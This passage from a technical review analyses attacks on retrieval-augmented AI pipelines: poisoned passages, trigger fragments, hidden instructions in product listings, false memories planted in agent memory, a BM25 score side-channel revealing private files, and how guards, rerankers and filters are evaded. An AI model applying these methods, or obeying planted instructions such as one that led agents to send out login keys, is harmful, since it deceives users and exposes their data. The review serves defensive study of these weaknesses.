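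In the second and third rows, the test queries were not in the attacker's sample. Filling the passage with copies of sample queries worked in 31% to 96% of trials when the attacker knew the exact query. It largely failed for topics on every encoder except the Contriever models.

In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages about it among the 8.8 million. The brand appeared in the top ten results for 76% of new questions about buying a phone. The iPhone, which about 115,000 passages mentioned, appeared roughly as often. Ten copies of the same advertisement without the optimised tokens never appeared in the top ten.

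Contriever, the encoder used in many earlier attack studies, is unusually vulnerable to planted passages. A single passage could reach the top ten for every query on a topic. One reason is that Contriever ranks documents by dot product, which depends on the length of a document's vector as well as its direction. For a query at (3, 4), a document with the same vector scores 25, but one at (8, 1) scores 28 even though it points in a different direction. Cosine similarity ignores length and would rank the first document well ahead. Success rates measured only on Contriever may therefore overstate how vulnerable other encoders are.

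*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) used Contriever to write planted passages that read almost as naturally as real ones. With one passage per query, 81% reached the top ten on MS MARCO. In a different test, on encoders not used to write the passages, the average was 65%. Such passages are hard to detect with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. A perplexity filter caught Ben-Tov and Sharif's original passages, but versions written to be more fluent, or with only ten added tokens, kept most of their effect. A filter on vector length worked better. It removed the long vectors of passages aimed at one of the Contriever models, and an attack adapted to evade it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries.

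### Separating the bait from the instruction

A hidden instruction rarely resembles what users ask. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that embedding lookup never returned their test instruction for an ordinary query on any of eleven collections. They therefore split the hostile document into an attack fragment, which contains the instruction, and a short trigger fragment in front of it, which moves the whole document's vector closer to the query's. The attacker can write the two fragments separately.

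This attacker needs less access than GASLITE's. He knows the target query and can send text to the encoder through its ordinary paid interface, but he sees neither its weights nor the collection. The program starts by treating every token as equally likely in each of ten positions. It draws 5,000 random fragments, measures how close each makes the document to the query, and keeps the best fifth. It then raises the probability of the tokens they contain:

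$$p_{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p(v)+\alpha\,\hat{p}(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the current probability of token *v* at a given position, $\hat{p}(v)$ is its share among the best fragments, and α, set to 0.55, controls how fast the probabilities change. If a token has a probability of 10% and appears in 30% of the best fragments, its probability rises to 21%. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the encoder, which cost $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's small embedding model.

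Chang and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 queries per collection and counted how often it reached the top five. With trigger fragments of five to ten tokens, the planted document almost always reached the top five on seven collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, and the rate typically exceeded 80% only with about 15 tokens. Success depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An attacker therefore has the best chance with questions that the collection answers poorly. Collection size didn't explain the difference between collections, since the attack worked well on one with 5.4 million documents.

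Larger and newer encoders resisted the attack no better. On a collection of financial questions, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials on each of the eight encoders. But the attack depended on knowing which encoder the target used. Fragments written for a small Qwen encoder worked in only 10% of trials on OpenAI's encoder, while those written for OpenAI's worked in 74% of trials on average across the eight.

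Rewording the user's query lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and optimising for several wordings at once restored it. In an email test where agents reworded the queries themselves, documents that copied the original question reached the top five results in as few as 56% of trials, while those with a trigger fragment did so in at least 98%. One planted email led a team of agents running GPT-4o to send out private login keys in up to 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent did so in at most 4%, so the attack's success depended on more than retrieval.

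### Text that misleads without an instruction

An attacker may only want people to see an advertisement or a false claim. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested two simple methods that need no access to any model. One inserts the query into an unrelated passage, and the other inserts an unrelated sentence into a passage that already ranks well.

They tried both on five encoders, four cross-encoders and two LLM judges, using MS MARCO passages and the TREC Deep Learning queries from 2019 and 2020. The table gives the share of attacks that reached the top five or, for the judges, received one of the two highest grades on a four-point scale.

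| Model | Type | Query inserted three times at the start of a random passage | Random sentence added at the end of a relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | encoder | 34% | 76% |
| E5, fine-tuned | encoder | 47% | 84% |
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 51% | 93% |
| MonoT5-base | cross-encoder | 61% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 0% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 1% | 60% |

The rows for encoders and cross-encoders aren't directly comparable because an encoder ranked the planted passage against the whole collection, while a cross-encoder ranked it against only the 100 passages BM25 selected. Both types were easy to mislead, and larger versions weren't consistently safer. Putting one copy of the query in a random passage succeeded against BGE-large in only 1% of trials, so repetition helps much more here than under BM25.

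The judges nearly always rejected random passages with the query inserted, unlike many of the models in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. But they gave high grades to relevant passages with a stray sentence added. Those grades are partly justified, since the passages still answer the question. The danger is that the reader also receives the added sentence, which could be an advertisement, a slur or an injected instruction, and the relevance score doesn't show that it is there. The encoders treated added sentences from a collection of hateful text about the same as random ones of similar length.

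An attacker can also generate the text instead of adding the sentence to an existing page. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a 100-word answer to each query and put a random sentence at the start. RankT5, another cross-encoder, ranked the resulting text first in 54% of trials, compared with 7% when they added the sentence to a real passage.

They also trained a small classifier to detect both kinds of insertion. It missed about 1% of the added random sentences on most collections but 9% on TREC-COVID, and it wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate passages on a finance forum. A second version, trained to recognise hateful insertions, wrongly flagged 13% of the forum's legitimate passages. A classifier could remove many malicious documents, but its error rates vary between collections, so an operator would have to measure them before relying on it.

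### Attacks that don't know the query

Knowing the topic helps an attacker who wants to promote a document. An attacker who wants to hide one can work with less information, because they can infer from the document which queries it would match. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add ten tokens to a page, as a forum user or Wikipedia editor could, but doesn't know the query, the encoder or the rest of the collection.

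One attack uses an LLM to write likely queries for a page. It then uses a substitute model to choose tokens that move the page away from those queries, while also rewriting the queries to bring them closer to the page. This is meant to find tokens that separate the page from its whole subject, which should work on encoders the attacker has never seen.

The effect was modest. Li and colleagues altered every relevant document in four subject areas and measured recall@50, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 50 results. Recall fell from 0.442 to 0.375 with an encoder built on Qwen1.5-7B, from 0.434 to 0.408 with Jina's encoder, and from 0.333 to 0.329 with Qwen3-Embedding.

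Reversing the method to make an unrelated document appear raised recall@50 only from 0.002 to 0.006. GASLITE achieved 5% to 20% across all subjects. Together, these results suggest that promoting a document without knowing the topic remains difficult.

BM25 should resist this kind of hiding, since adding ten words to the 100-word document in the earlier dilution example would reduce the query word's contribution to its score by less than 3%.

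An attacker can also change the query. *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) searches for a suffix of up to five tokens that makes the lookup return a chosen wrong document. Wang and Yu used the same search against embeddings and BM25, replacing only the similarity score. BM25 offers no special protection, since a rare word from the wrong document is an effective suffix.

### Combining keywords and embeddings

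A hybrid search runs BM25 and embedding lookup and merges the results. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common method, gives a document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A document that is first in one list and missing from the other gets 0.016 points, while one that is twentieth in both gets 0.025. The hybrid therefore favours documents that rank well in both lists, and an attacker can raise a document's rank in both by copying the query into it.

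Sung and colleagues compared four kinds of lookup under the same attack, with five planted documents per query. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an older method that makes vectors based on which words occur together in a collection, and BGE-small is a modern encoder. NFCorpus, the medical collection, has 3,633 documents. The table shows nDCG@10 before and after the attack.

| Lookup | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NFCorpus, before | NFCorpus, after |
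|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.181 |
| LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 0.221 | 0.131 |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.267 | 0.160 |
| BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 0.345 | 0.205 |

All four lost about 60% of their score on SciFact and about 40% on NFCorpus. A planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and for 82% to 99% of NFCorpus queries. The hybrid gave no protection, and a single planted document reached its top ten for every SciFact query. Sung and colleagues didn't test BM25 combined with a modern encoder, but the same documents worked against each separately, so the combination would probably have failed too.

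The attacker needed only part of the query. Sung and colleagues tested 162 long SciFact queries, giving the attacker two random words from each, about a fifth of its useful words. A planted document still reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for 40% of the queries, and for 90% when the attacker had four words.

Another defense rejected documents that contained at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity. This removed documents that copied the whole query and only slightly reduced nDCG@10 without an attack on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus it halved, from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because queries there have only two or three useful words and many legitimate documents contain them all. Attacks that copied only four words still succeeded for 78% of SciFact queries. A stricter limit of 40% stopped most of these attacks but left the search almost useless, with an nDCG@10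 of 0.082.

Combining keyword and embedding lookup helps against documents optimised only for embeddings. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. The attack required both documents to reach the top five results. Both did in 19 of 50 trials with embedding lookup alone, but in none with the hybrid, whether the keyword score (BM25) counted for 30%, 50% or 70% of the total.

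Thornton then optimised the documents for both kinds of lookup and reports success in 20% to 44% of trials. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 38%, which counts pairs that the search returned. By that measure, the new attack succeeded in all 25 trials at every setting. The 20% to 44% counts only pairs that also stayed out of the results for harmless queries, a stricter test that the original attack passed in 6% of trials. The new attack also had an easier target, a sample of 2,000 documents.

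Giving BM25 more weight made the second attack more successful by the stricter test, which weakens the case for Thornton's advice to give it at least half the weight. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the hybrid returned both planted documents in every trial, as embedding lookup did, even though Thornton had optimised them only for embeddings. A hybrid therefore hinders attackers who ignore keywords, but it gives little assurance against those who know it is in use.

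### Filters, permissions and trusted sources

A document that fails a filter can't make up for it with better wording, as it could with a low score. But this protection is lost if outsiders can set the labels that the filter checks. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) attacked systems that search images together with text descriptions, and made them return the attacker's entries by changing only the descriptions. Those systems used embeddings, but a keyword filter on descriptions that outsiders can edit would have the same weakness.

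Permissions are a common kind of filter. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls access control the first line of defence but notes that it works poorly against injected instructions in documents that anyone may read. Permission rules usually control who can read a document, so they don't stop an attacker from adding a poisoned one. For example, someone who receives a hostile email from a stranger is entitled to read it. To keep hostile text out, a company would also have to restrict who can write to the collections its assistant searches.

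An allowlist limits the search to approved sources. It should stop an attacker who sets up a new website, but it can't stop one who posts on an approved site that accepts comments or reviews, the route used in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. None of the studies discussed here measured how many attacks an allowlist prevents or how many useful documents it excludes.

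BM25 can also leak information about private documents when permissions are applied after scoring. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examines systems that score documents using word counts from the whole collection, then hide those the user may not see. An attacker who wants to know whether a private file contains a certain word adds two documents, one containing that word and one containing a random string. He searches for each and compares the scores. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs only in his own document has a weight of 8.80. If one private file also contains it, the weight falls to 8.29, and the lower score reveals the match. A separate index for each permission group would prevent this, because the counts would cover only documents that the user may read.

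The table compares model-free lookup with a pipeline that uses embedding lookup, an LLM rewriter and an LLM reranker. In both cases, an LLM writes the answer.

| Threat | Effect of model-free lookup | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A document instructs the reranker | removed | no LLM ranks the documents |
| Hostile text makes a rewriter leak data or drop a filter | removed | no LLM writes the query |
| Meaningless tokens pull a document's vector toward a query | removed | the lookup uses no vectors |
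| A few added tokens hide an honest document | reduced | they only make the document slightly longer |
| One planted passage appears for many questions on a topic | reduced | it must share words with each question |
| A document copies the expected question | unchanged with BM25, reduced by filters on labels the attacker can't set | BM25 rewards matching words, whoever wrote them |
| A relevant document contains an added sentence | unchanged | the document still matches the query |
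| Someone adds words to the user's query | unchanged | the lookup matches whatever words it receives |
| A retrieved document instructs the answering model | unchanged | the answering model still reads it |
| A retrieved document contains a false statement | unchanged | lookup doesn't check facts |
| Scores reveal words in private files | added by BM25 if permission groups share an index | word weights depend on every document counted |

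## Tests of whole pipelines: which attacks reach the answer

A hostile document changes an answer only if the search returns it, the reranker keeps it and the answering model acts on it. Researchers who test a single stage assume that the attack succeeds at the others. To test all the stages together, they have to edit a document in the collection, rebuild the index and run the query again from the start.

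Few studies tested whole pipelines before 2026. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four benchmarks of generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing web pages so that AI assistants mention them more. All four gave the answering model a fixed set of documents, with no retrieval or reranking. Kim and colleagues built a full pipeline over 171,003 web pages, with BM25, a cross-encoder and an answering model. They took pages that already reached the answering model, had an LLM rewrite them, and reran the queries. Rewriting only the body text made pages slightly more visible in the answers, but some pages dropped out of the search results. These were edits an ordinary publisher might make and contained no hidden instructions, but an attacker's edit also changes a document's words and can make it drop out in the same way.

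### Seven attacks on a product search

Yin and colleagues tested attacks under these conditions in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They used Amazon product listings, each made up of a title and bullet points. BM25 or an embedding lookup selected ten products, a listwise LLM reranker ordered them, and the answering model read the first five and recommended three. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the answering model.

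Before the attack, the reranker had ranked the target products sixth or tenth, so the answering model had not received any of them. If it recommended one after the attack, the edit was the cause. With 200 queries for each type of lookup and two starting positions, each attack had 800 targets.

For comparison, Yin and colleagues ran a frozen-context test, in which the edited product kept its place among the ten candidates regardless of how the edit changed its lookup score. The table shows the results as percentages for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two types of lookup.

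| Attack | Still in the lookup's top ten | In the reranker's top five | In the recommendations | In the recommendations, frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59 | 21 | 15 | 44 |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 95 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| CORE, written as a review | 92 | 61 | 47 | 55 |
| TAP | 88 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| StealthRank | 77 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-stage optimisation | 77 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
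| STS, an earlier gradient method | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed instruction is Qian and colleagues' redefinition of relevance. It put the product among the recommendations 15% of the time. That figure is the product of three rates:

$$0.59\times0.35\times0.72\approx0.15$$

The lookup kept 59% of the edited listings, the reranker moved 35% of those into its top five, and the answering model recommended 72% of the edited listings it read.

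Yin and colleagues attribute the first loss to dilution, because the instruction contains few words that a shopper would type. BM25 kept 51% of these listings, and the embedding lookup kept 68%.

In the frozen-context test, 69% of listings with the instruction reached the reranker's top five, about twice the share among listings that survived a real lookup. Position probably explains part of the gap. The frozen test placed the edited listing last among the ten candidates, where Qwen3-8B is easier to influence. When Yin and colleagues moved the same listings from the tenth slot to the sixth, the share that reached the reranker's top three fell from 66% to 31%. In the full pipeline, the lookup determines the slot. A frozen-context test can therefore favour the attacker both by guaranteeing that the document is present and by placing it where the reranker is most susceptible.

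### Persuasive text and optimised strings

In the two CORE attacks, an LLM writes short buying advice or a customer review that praises the product, then revises it for up to five rounds. The examples in the LLM's prompt contain praise but no commands, so the method is closer to relevance manipulation than to prompt injection, although Yin and colleagues group it with injections. The reasoning version tends to repeat the shopper's query several times, which improves its ranking in the lookup. This version was the only one of the four stronger attacks to do better in the full pipeline than in the frozen test.

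TAP's texts can contain commands to promote the product. The answering model recommended 94% of the TAP listings it read, but only 43% of the listings reached it. Much of the loss occurred at the reranker, which ranked many listings sixth to tenth.

The three gradient-based methods put the product among the recommendations in 2% of trials or fewer. Yin and colleagues say these attacks fail before they reach the answering model, but their rates were just as low in the frozen test, so the extra stages explain little of the failure. These attacks were also the slowest, taking between 18 and 40 minutes per query on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with a little over a minute for TAP or CORE.

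The error in a frozen test also depends on the product's starting position. From tenth place, the average success rate over the seven attacks was 30% in the frozen test and 23% in the full pipeline. From sixth place, it was 33% in both. The fixed instruction still did worse in the full pipeline (29% instead of 45%), but the two CORE attacks did better (66% and 70% instead of 58% and 56%). Frozen tests greatly overstate the success of attacks that ignore the lookup and can understate the success of those that repeat the query, so a designer can't correct published frozen-test results by subtracting a fixed amount.

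The type of lookup made little difference. On the 55 queries shared by the BM25 and embedding samples, only the CORE reasoning texts did consistently better with one type of lookup than the other. Embedding lookup placed these texts about two positions higher than BM25 did and raised their chance of reaching the reranker's top five by about 20 percentage points.

### How a reranker both helps and hinders an attacker

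To isolate the reranker's effect, Yin and colleagues kept the lookup fixed, put the edited listing in tenth place and compared three arrangements. In the first, the answering model read all ten listings in the lookup's order. In the second, it read all ten in the reranker's order. In the third, it read only the reranker's top five.

Reordering raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.5 points for the fixed instruction, CORE and TAP, and 4.5 points for the gradient-based methods. Cutting the list to five then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The cut hardly affected the fixed instruction, which was usually in the top five if it had worked, but it lowered TAP's success rate by 17 points, to slightly below its rate with no reranker.

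Overall, the LLM reranker made the attacks about 12 points more successful. This comparison understates the reranker's effect because the answering model in the first arrangement read ten listings. If it had read only the lookup's first five, a listing fixed in tenth place could never have reached the answer. A reranker is meant to move good documents up from low positions, so a document that can influence the reranker can move up too.

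A reranker that moves a hostile listing toward the front gets it into the answering model's input and puts it where that model is more likely to choose it. Yin and colleagues gave the same ten listings directly to the answering model and again swapped the sixth and tenth slots. Unlike the reranker, the answering model favoured hostile listings that came earlier. Among products that had originally ranked tenth, it recommended 40% of the CORE review listings when they were in the sixth slot and 30% when they were in the tenth.

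These results come from one small model and one shop. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is vulnerable, and they left out query rewriting, customer ratings and sales history. Sellers can't easily forge ratings or sales history, so real product searches may be harder to manipulate.

### False answers behind a cross-encoder

Two other studies from 2026 reranked documents with cross-encoders, which don't follow instructions, instead of an LLM. In both, the attacker adds documents to a collection so that the assistant gives a particular false answer to a particular question.

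In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues planted five documents for each of 500 questions. An embedding lookup passed 100 candidates to a small cross-encoder, either MiniLM or ELECTRA, for reranking, and the answering model read the best five. The researchers had trained both rerankers on 1,000 other questions with ordinary documents, without any examples of attacks.

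*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added chunking as well as reranking, with MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base as the rerankers. The table shows the percentage of replies on Natural Questions that contained the attacker's false answer. The first study used Llama-3-8B as the answering model, and the second used GPT-4o.

| Study | Attack | Lookup only | With reranking (and chunking, in the second study) |
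|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, MiniLM | instruction to give the false answer | 67 | 2 |
| Yang and colleagues, MiniLM | claim that the correct answer is out of date | 86 | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, MiniLM | PoisonedRAG, the question followed by a false passage | 73 | 35 |
| Yang and colleagues, MiniLM | redesigned passage | 92 | 63 |
| Yang and colleagues, MiniLM | redesigned passage with altered characters | 82 | 72 |
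| Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 88 | 13 |
| Nie and colleagues | Joint-GCG, optimised for the lookup and the answering model | 94 | 32 |
| Nie and colleagues | redesigned passage | 93 | 92 |

Both studies found that reranking stopped most of the older attacks and few of the redesigned ones. Yang and colleagues call the protection a "free lunch", since ordinary training was enough to produce it. But they also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, which removes the advantage a poisoned document gets from copying the question. The experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from this step and how much from the cross-encoder. Tamber and Lin's tests had no such step, and a MiniLM cross-encoder ranked random passages containing the inserted question in its top five about half the time.

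The reranker's protection also depended on the lookup. On HotpotQA, the attack that contained an instruction succeeded in 10% of cases when the Contriever encoder supplied the candidates to the MiniLM reranker, and in 64% when the ANCE encoder did. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it means that a reranker can't be described as safe without specifying the lookup that precedes it.

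For the redesigned attack, GPT-4o wrote each passage in the style of an encyclopaedia. The passage gives the false answer in its first sentence, supports it with plausible context and stays on the subject. This version requires no access to the pipeline's models. A stronger version uses the reranker's weights to find characters that raise the passage's score when changed. It changes an average of about five characters per passage, or 1.3% of the text. Yang and colleagues consider the result natural and readable, but their published example has several obvious misspellings in a single sentence.

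Even one such document, with altered characters, produced the false answer for 59% of Natural Questions and 32% of MS MARCO questions. With five documents, using BM25 instead of Contriever for the lookup lowered the rate on Natural Questions from 72% to 49%, a useful but partial reduction.

Two other defences also gave partial protection. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the rate from 72% to 64%. TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of documents and resolves conflicts between them, lowered it to 48% but made 100 queries take 17 minutes instead of 3.4. A filter for improbable text could not separate the redesigned passages from legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues tested the filter only on the version without altered characters, and misspellings might make the other version easier to catch.

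### What chunking does to a poisoned document

A document can match a question well as a whole and still contain no single chunk that does. Nie and colleagues measure this loss with a signal retention rate:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\,s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here *s* is the similarity score from the lookup, *q* is the question, *D* is the whole document and *c* is one of its chunks. If the document scores 0.8 and its best chunk scores 0.4, the rate is 0.5. In the tests, rerankers reliably selected a chunk only when the rate was about 0.7 or higher.

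With chunks of 128 characters, three earlier attacks had median rates between 0.30 and 0.34, while the redesigned attack had a median rate of 0.81. The redesigned attack optimises a document for several chunk sizes at once, randomly shifts the chunk boundaries during optimisation, and makes every chunk state the false answer on its own. It also uses a substitute reranker to raise each chunk's score.

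Smaller chunks weakened even this attack. Its success rate was 88% to 94% with 512-character chunks and 80% to 86% with 128-character chunks. Late chunking reduced the 128-character rate further, to between 70% and 77%. In late chunking, the encoder reads the whole document before the software divides it, so each chunk's vector reflects some of the surrounding text.

These chunks are very short, however, at roughly 20 to 85 English words. Many pipelines use chunks of several hundred words, which would leave most short poisoned passages intact. The main comparison also added chunking and reranking together, so the fall from 88% to 13% for PoisonedRAG can't be attributed to either one alone.

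Nie and colleagues tested the redesigned attack by removing its parts one at a time. Optimising only for the lookup brought success down to 14%, about the level of the older attacks. The attack succeeded in 43% of cases without the term that keeps each chunk on the subject, and in 56% without the reranker score. The reranker score therefore mattered less than the subject term, although Nie and colleagues call it the most important ingredient. Its smaller effect fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a passage written to a few stylistic rules got past the reranker most of the time without any optimisation, so an attacker may need little more than a short, direct and confident false statement.

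### Can a guard detect the texts that get through?

A guard is a separate model that reads each document and flags suspicious ones. Yin and colleagues tested three that anyone can download. Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter model that looks for injections, caught nearly all the fixed instructions and most of the STS strings. It caught almost none of the CORE or TAP texts, the three attacks most likely to reach the recommendations. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which screen for harmful content in general, missed most attacks of every kind, although Llama Guard did better on STS.

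Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries and tested it on different queries. They report F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really are hostile, with recall, the share of hostile documents that the guard flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The guard's F1 averaged 96.9% with equal numbers of attacked and clean listings. When about one listing in ten was attacked, as in a reranked list with one attacked product, F1 fell to 81.2% and the share of alarms that were false rose from 2.8% to 29.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance, not to the guard flagging clean text more readily.

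Their averages make it possible to check. If the guard catches a share *t* of hostile listings and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones, and there are *r* clean listings for each hostile one, the share of false alarms is

$$\frac{rf}{rf+t}$$

The balanced results imply that *t* is about 96.5% and *f* about 2.75%. With nine clean listings for each hostile one (*r* = 9), the formula gives 0.2475/(0.2475 + 0.965), or 20.4%. Imbalance alone therefore explains a rise from 2.8% to 20.4%, about two-thirds of the increase to 29.2%. To reach 29.2% at the same ratio, the guard would have to flag about 4.4% of clean listings.

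The way the researchers built the test could explain some of the remainder. If they included queries where the lookup had already dropped the hostile listing, there were more than nine clean listings for each hostile one. At the average survival rate, this would raise the expected share of false alarms to about 24%, still below 29.2%. The two tests also used different clean listings. The balanced test used the original versions of the attacked products, while the other used competing products from the same results, which may look more like the promotional texts that the guard had learned to flag.

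A false alarm rate of 4.4% would be inconvenient in a real shop. If each search returned ten honest listings, the guard would raise about four false alarms every ten searches. If only one listing in a thousand were hostile, around 98% of alarms would be false. An operator could use such a guard to lower a listing's rank or send it to a human reviewer, but automatic removal would mostly remove honest listings.

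General-purpose guards did no better against false claims on web pages. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) used 247 questions with five web pages each. An LLM rewrote one page per question to include a false claim in fluent prose, with no injection. The pages then went through a combined BM25 and embedding search and a cross-encoder. The attack scored 55.7% on average across three answering models, counting replies that hedged the claim or gave it alongside the truth as half a success. Llama Guard 3 lowered this score by 3.2 percentage points. Granite Guardian lowered it by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

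A third defence asked the answering model to check whether the retrieved text supported the model's reply. This is a poor test for poisoning, because a false document supports a reply that repeats it. With Llama 4 Scout, the defence also rejected 98% of replies when there was no attack.

Zheng and colleagues also trained their own small guard, with 184 million parameters, on pairs of rewrites that either kept a page's facts or distorted them. It lowered the score to 29% with almost no loss in reply quality. It worked even better on pages rewritten by GPT-5.5, although its training texts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had learned more than one model's style. But the lookup chose from only five pages per question, so this test is closer to a frozen context than to a web search. It measures how well the guard protects the answering model, but gives little evidence of how often such a page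 would reach that model.

Neither team tested its guard against attackers who adapt to it. Yin and colleagues trained their guard on the same seven attacks they tested it on, so its score doesn't measure how well it handles attacks it wasn't trained on. CORE and TAP already revise their texts in response to feedback. An attacker who could run the guard might add its result to that feedback and keep only the versions that pass.

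### Why single-stage tests give much higher rates

Qian and colleagues' attack, which redefines relevance, succeeded in 100% of listwise trials on some models but affected the recommendations in 15% of cases in this whole-pipeline test. Both figures can be right because the laboratory trials tested only the reranker. For the recommendations to change, the document must also stay in the pipeline, and a second model's output must also favor it.

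The choice of model accounts for part of the difference. In the laboratory replication, Qwen3-8B followed the redefinition in only 38% of listwise trials. Even if Yin and colleagues had used a reranker that always followed it, their lookup would have capped the fixed instruction's success rate at 59% from tenth place and 75% from sixth, and the answering model could have reduced those rates further. The 15% figure therefore applies to one combination of models and could be several times higher with another.

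The lookup limits only attackers who leave the instruction unchanged. Adding the shopper's likely words would offset the dilution under BM25, as in Sung and colleagues' planted documents, and a trigger fragment like Chang and colleagues' would do the same for embedding lookup. No pipeline study tested the fixed instruction together with repeated query words, but judging by the 95% survival of the CORE reasoning texts, most listings that combine the two would probably get past the lookup.

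It is also unclear how much safer a cross-encoder is than an LLM reranker in the same position. The fixed instruction often moved up the list under Qwen3-8B in the frozen-context test, while MiniLM almost eliminated an attack that relied on an instruction. This difference is expected from the two designs, but the studies also differ in their documents, training and attack wording, and only Yang and colleagues appended the question to every candidate. Running the same edited documents through one pipeline, first with an LLM reranker and then with a cross-encoder, would show how much safer the cross-encoder is.

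## Agent memory searched with and without a language model

An assistant with a memory searches notes from past conversations when the user returns. An attacker can use a document to make the assistant store a false memory. Security companies have also reported this tactic outside the laboratory. Suppose our employee asks her assistant to summarise a hotel brochure, and hidden text in it leads the assistant to store "The user's company requires bookings at the Riverside Hotel". The next session doesn't include the brochure, but the memory is still there when she plans a trip.

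Memory lends itself to comparing designs, because researchers can keep the same false memories and change the way the assistant searches for them.

### Three ways to search for the same false memories

Pulipaka and colleagues came close to a direct comparison in *Hidden in Memory*. They prepared 400 false memories. Half concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a large debt. The other half described harmful working habits, such as uploading every finished file to an outside address. Assistants paraphrase what they store, so the researchers asked six models to save the false memories and used each model's wording. If a model refused, they used another model's wording. They paired half the memories with a related conversation or task and half with an unrelated one.

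The first search method put every memory in the prompt, as ChatGPT does. The second gave the user's query and all the memories to an LLM, GPT-OSS-20B, which selected the useful ones. The third was embedding lookup with the encoder Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, which returned the nearest 15 or 5 memories. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each method retrieved the false memory. Each range covers the six models' wordings.

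| Search method | Preferences and beliefs, related query | Same, unrelated query | Working habits, related task | Same, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All memories in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLM selector | 90–95 | 3–8 | 94–98 | 13–19 |
| Embedding lookup, nearest 15 | 97–99 | 34–44 | 100 | 99 |
| Embedding lookup, nearest 5 | 90–92 | 3–6 | 100 | 98–99 |

The paper's main results give 18% instead of 19% as the selector's highest rate on unrelated tasks.

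When the query was related to the false memory, every method nearly always found it. The search worked correctly, since a memory about required hotels is relevant to a question about where to stay, but neither the selector nor the encoder can detect that the memory is false.

The methods differed more on unrelated queries, partly because they returned different numbers of memories. The LLM selector could leave out anything it considered irrelevant. Embedding lookup had no minimum score, so it always returned 15 or 5 memories from a store of 40 to 60. Fifteen random memories would include the false one 25% to 37.5% of the time, not far below the observed 34% to 44%. Five random memories would include it 8% to 12.5% of the time, more often than the five-memory lookup did. For preferences and beliefs, returning only five memories kept out unrelated ones about as well as the LLM did.

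Chance can't explain the 98% to 99% for working habits. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between the planted habits and the tasks people give agents. Their test design probably strengthened this effect. They made the "unrelated" tasks by shuffling tasks written for other false memories, so nearly all were requests for office or technical work. The harmless memories were ordinary facts about users, so a planted rule about finished files may well have been the closest match in the store to almost any work request. A store with fifty genuine working rules would have contained more memories likely to match such requests.

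The comparison is also flawed because the researchers enlarged the store to 40 to 60 memories only for embedding lookup, so the LLM selector chose from a different pool. The attack also rewords a memory to bring its vector closer to likely queries, which could help the attack under embedding lookup but isn't designed to influence an LLM selector.

The comparison doesn't include search without a model, because one method puts every memory in the prompt without searching and the other two each run a model. BM25 would find the Riverside memory only for questions that share words with it, such as one about company bookings. This doesn't show whether keyword search finds a user's genuine memories accurately enough.

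### From a retrieved memory to a changed answer

A false memory does harm only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues multiply the three rates:

$$\text{success}=\text{injection rate}\times\text{retrieval rate}\times\text{usage rate}$$

Attack documents got GPT-5.4 to store 94% of false preferences and beliefs. On related queries, the selector retrieved 95.7% of those stored, and the model used 45.6% of those retrieved, so the attack succeeded in 41% of cases overall.

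The next table gives these combined rates for five models, in per cent.

| Search method | Preferences and beliefs, related query | Same, unrelated query | Working habits, related task | Same, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All memories in the prompt | 41–80 | 0–5 | 3–68 | 0–11 |
| LLM selector | 41–74 | 0–1 | 3–66 | 0–5 |
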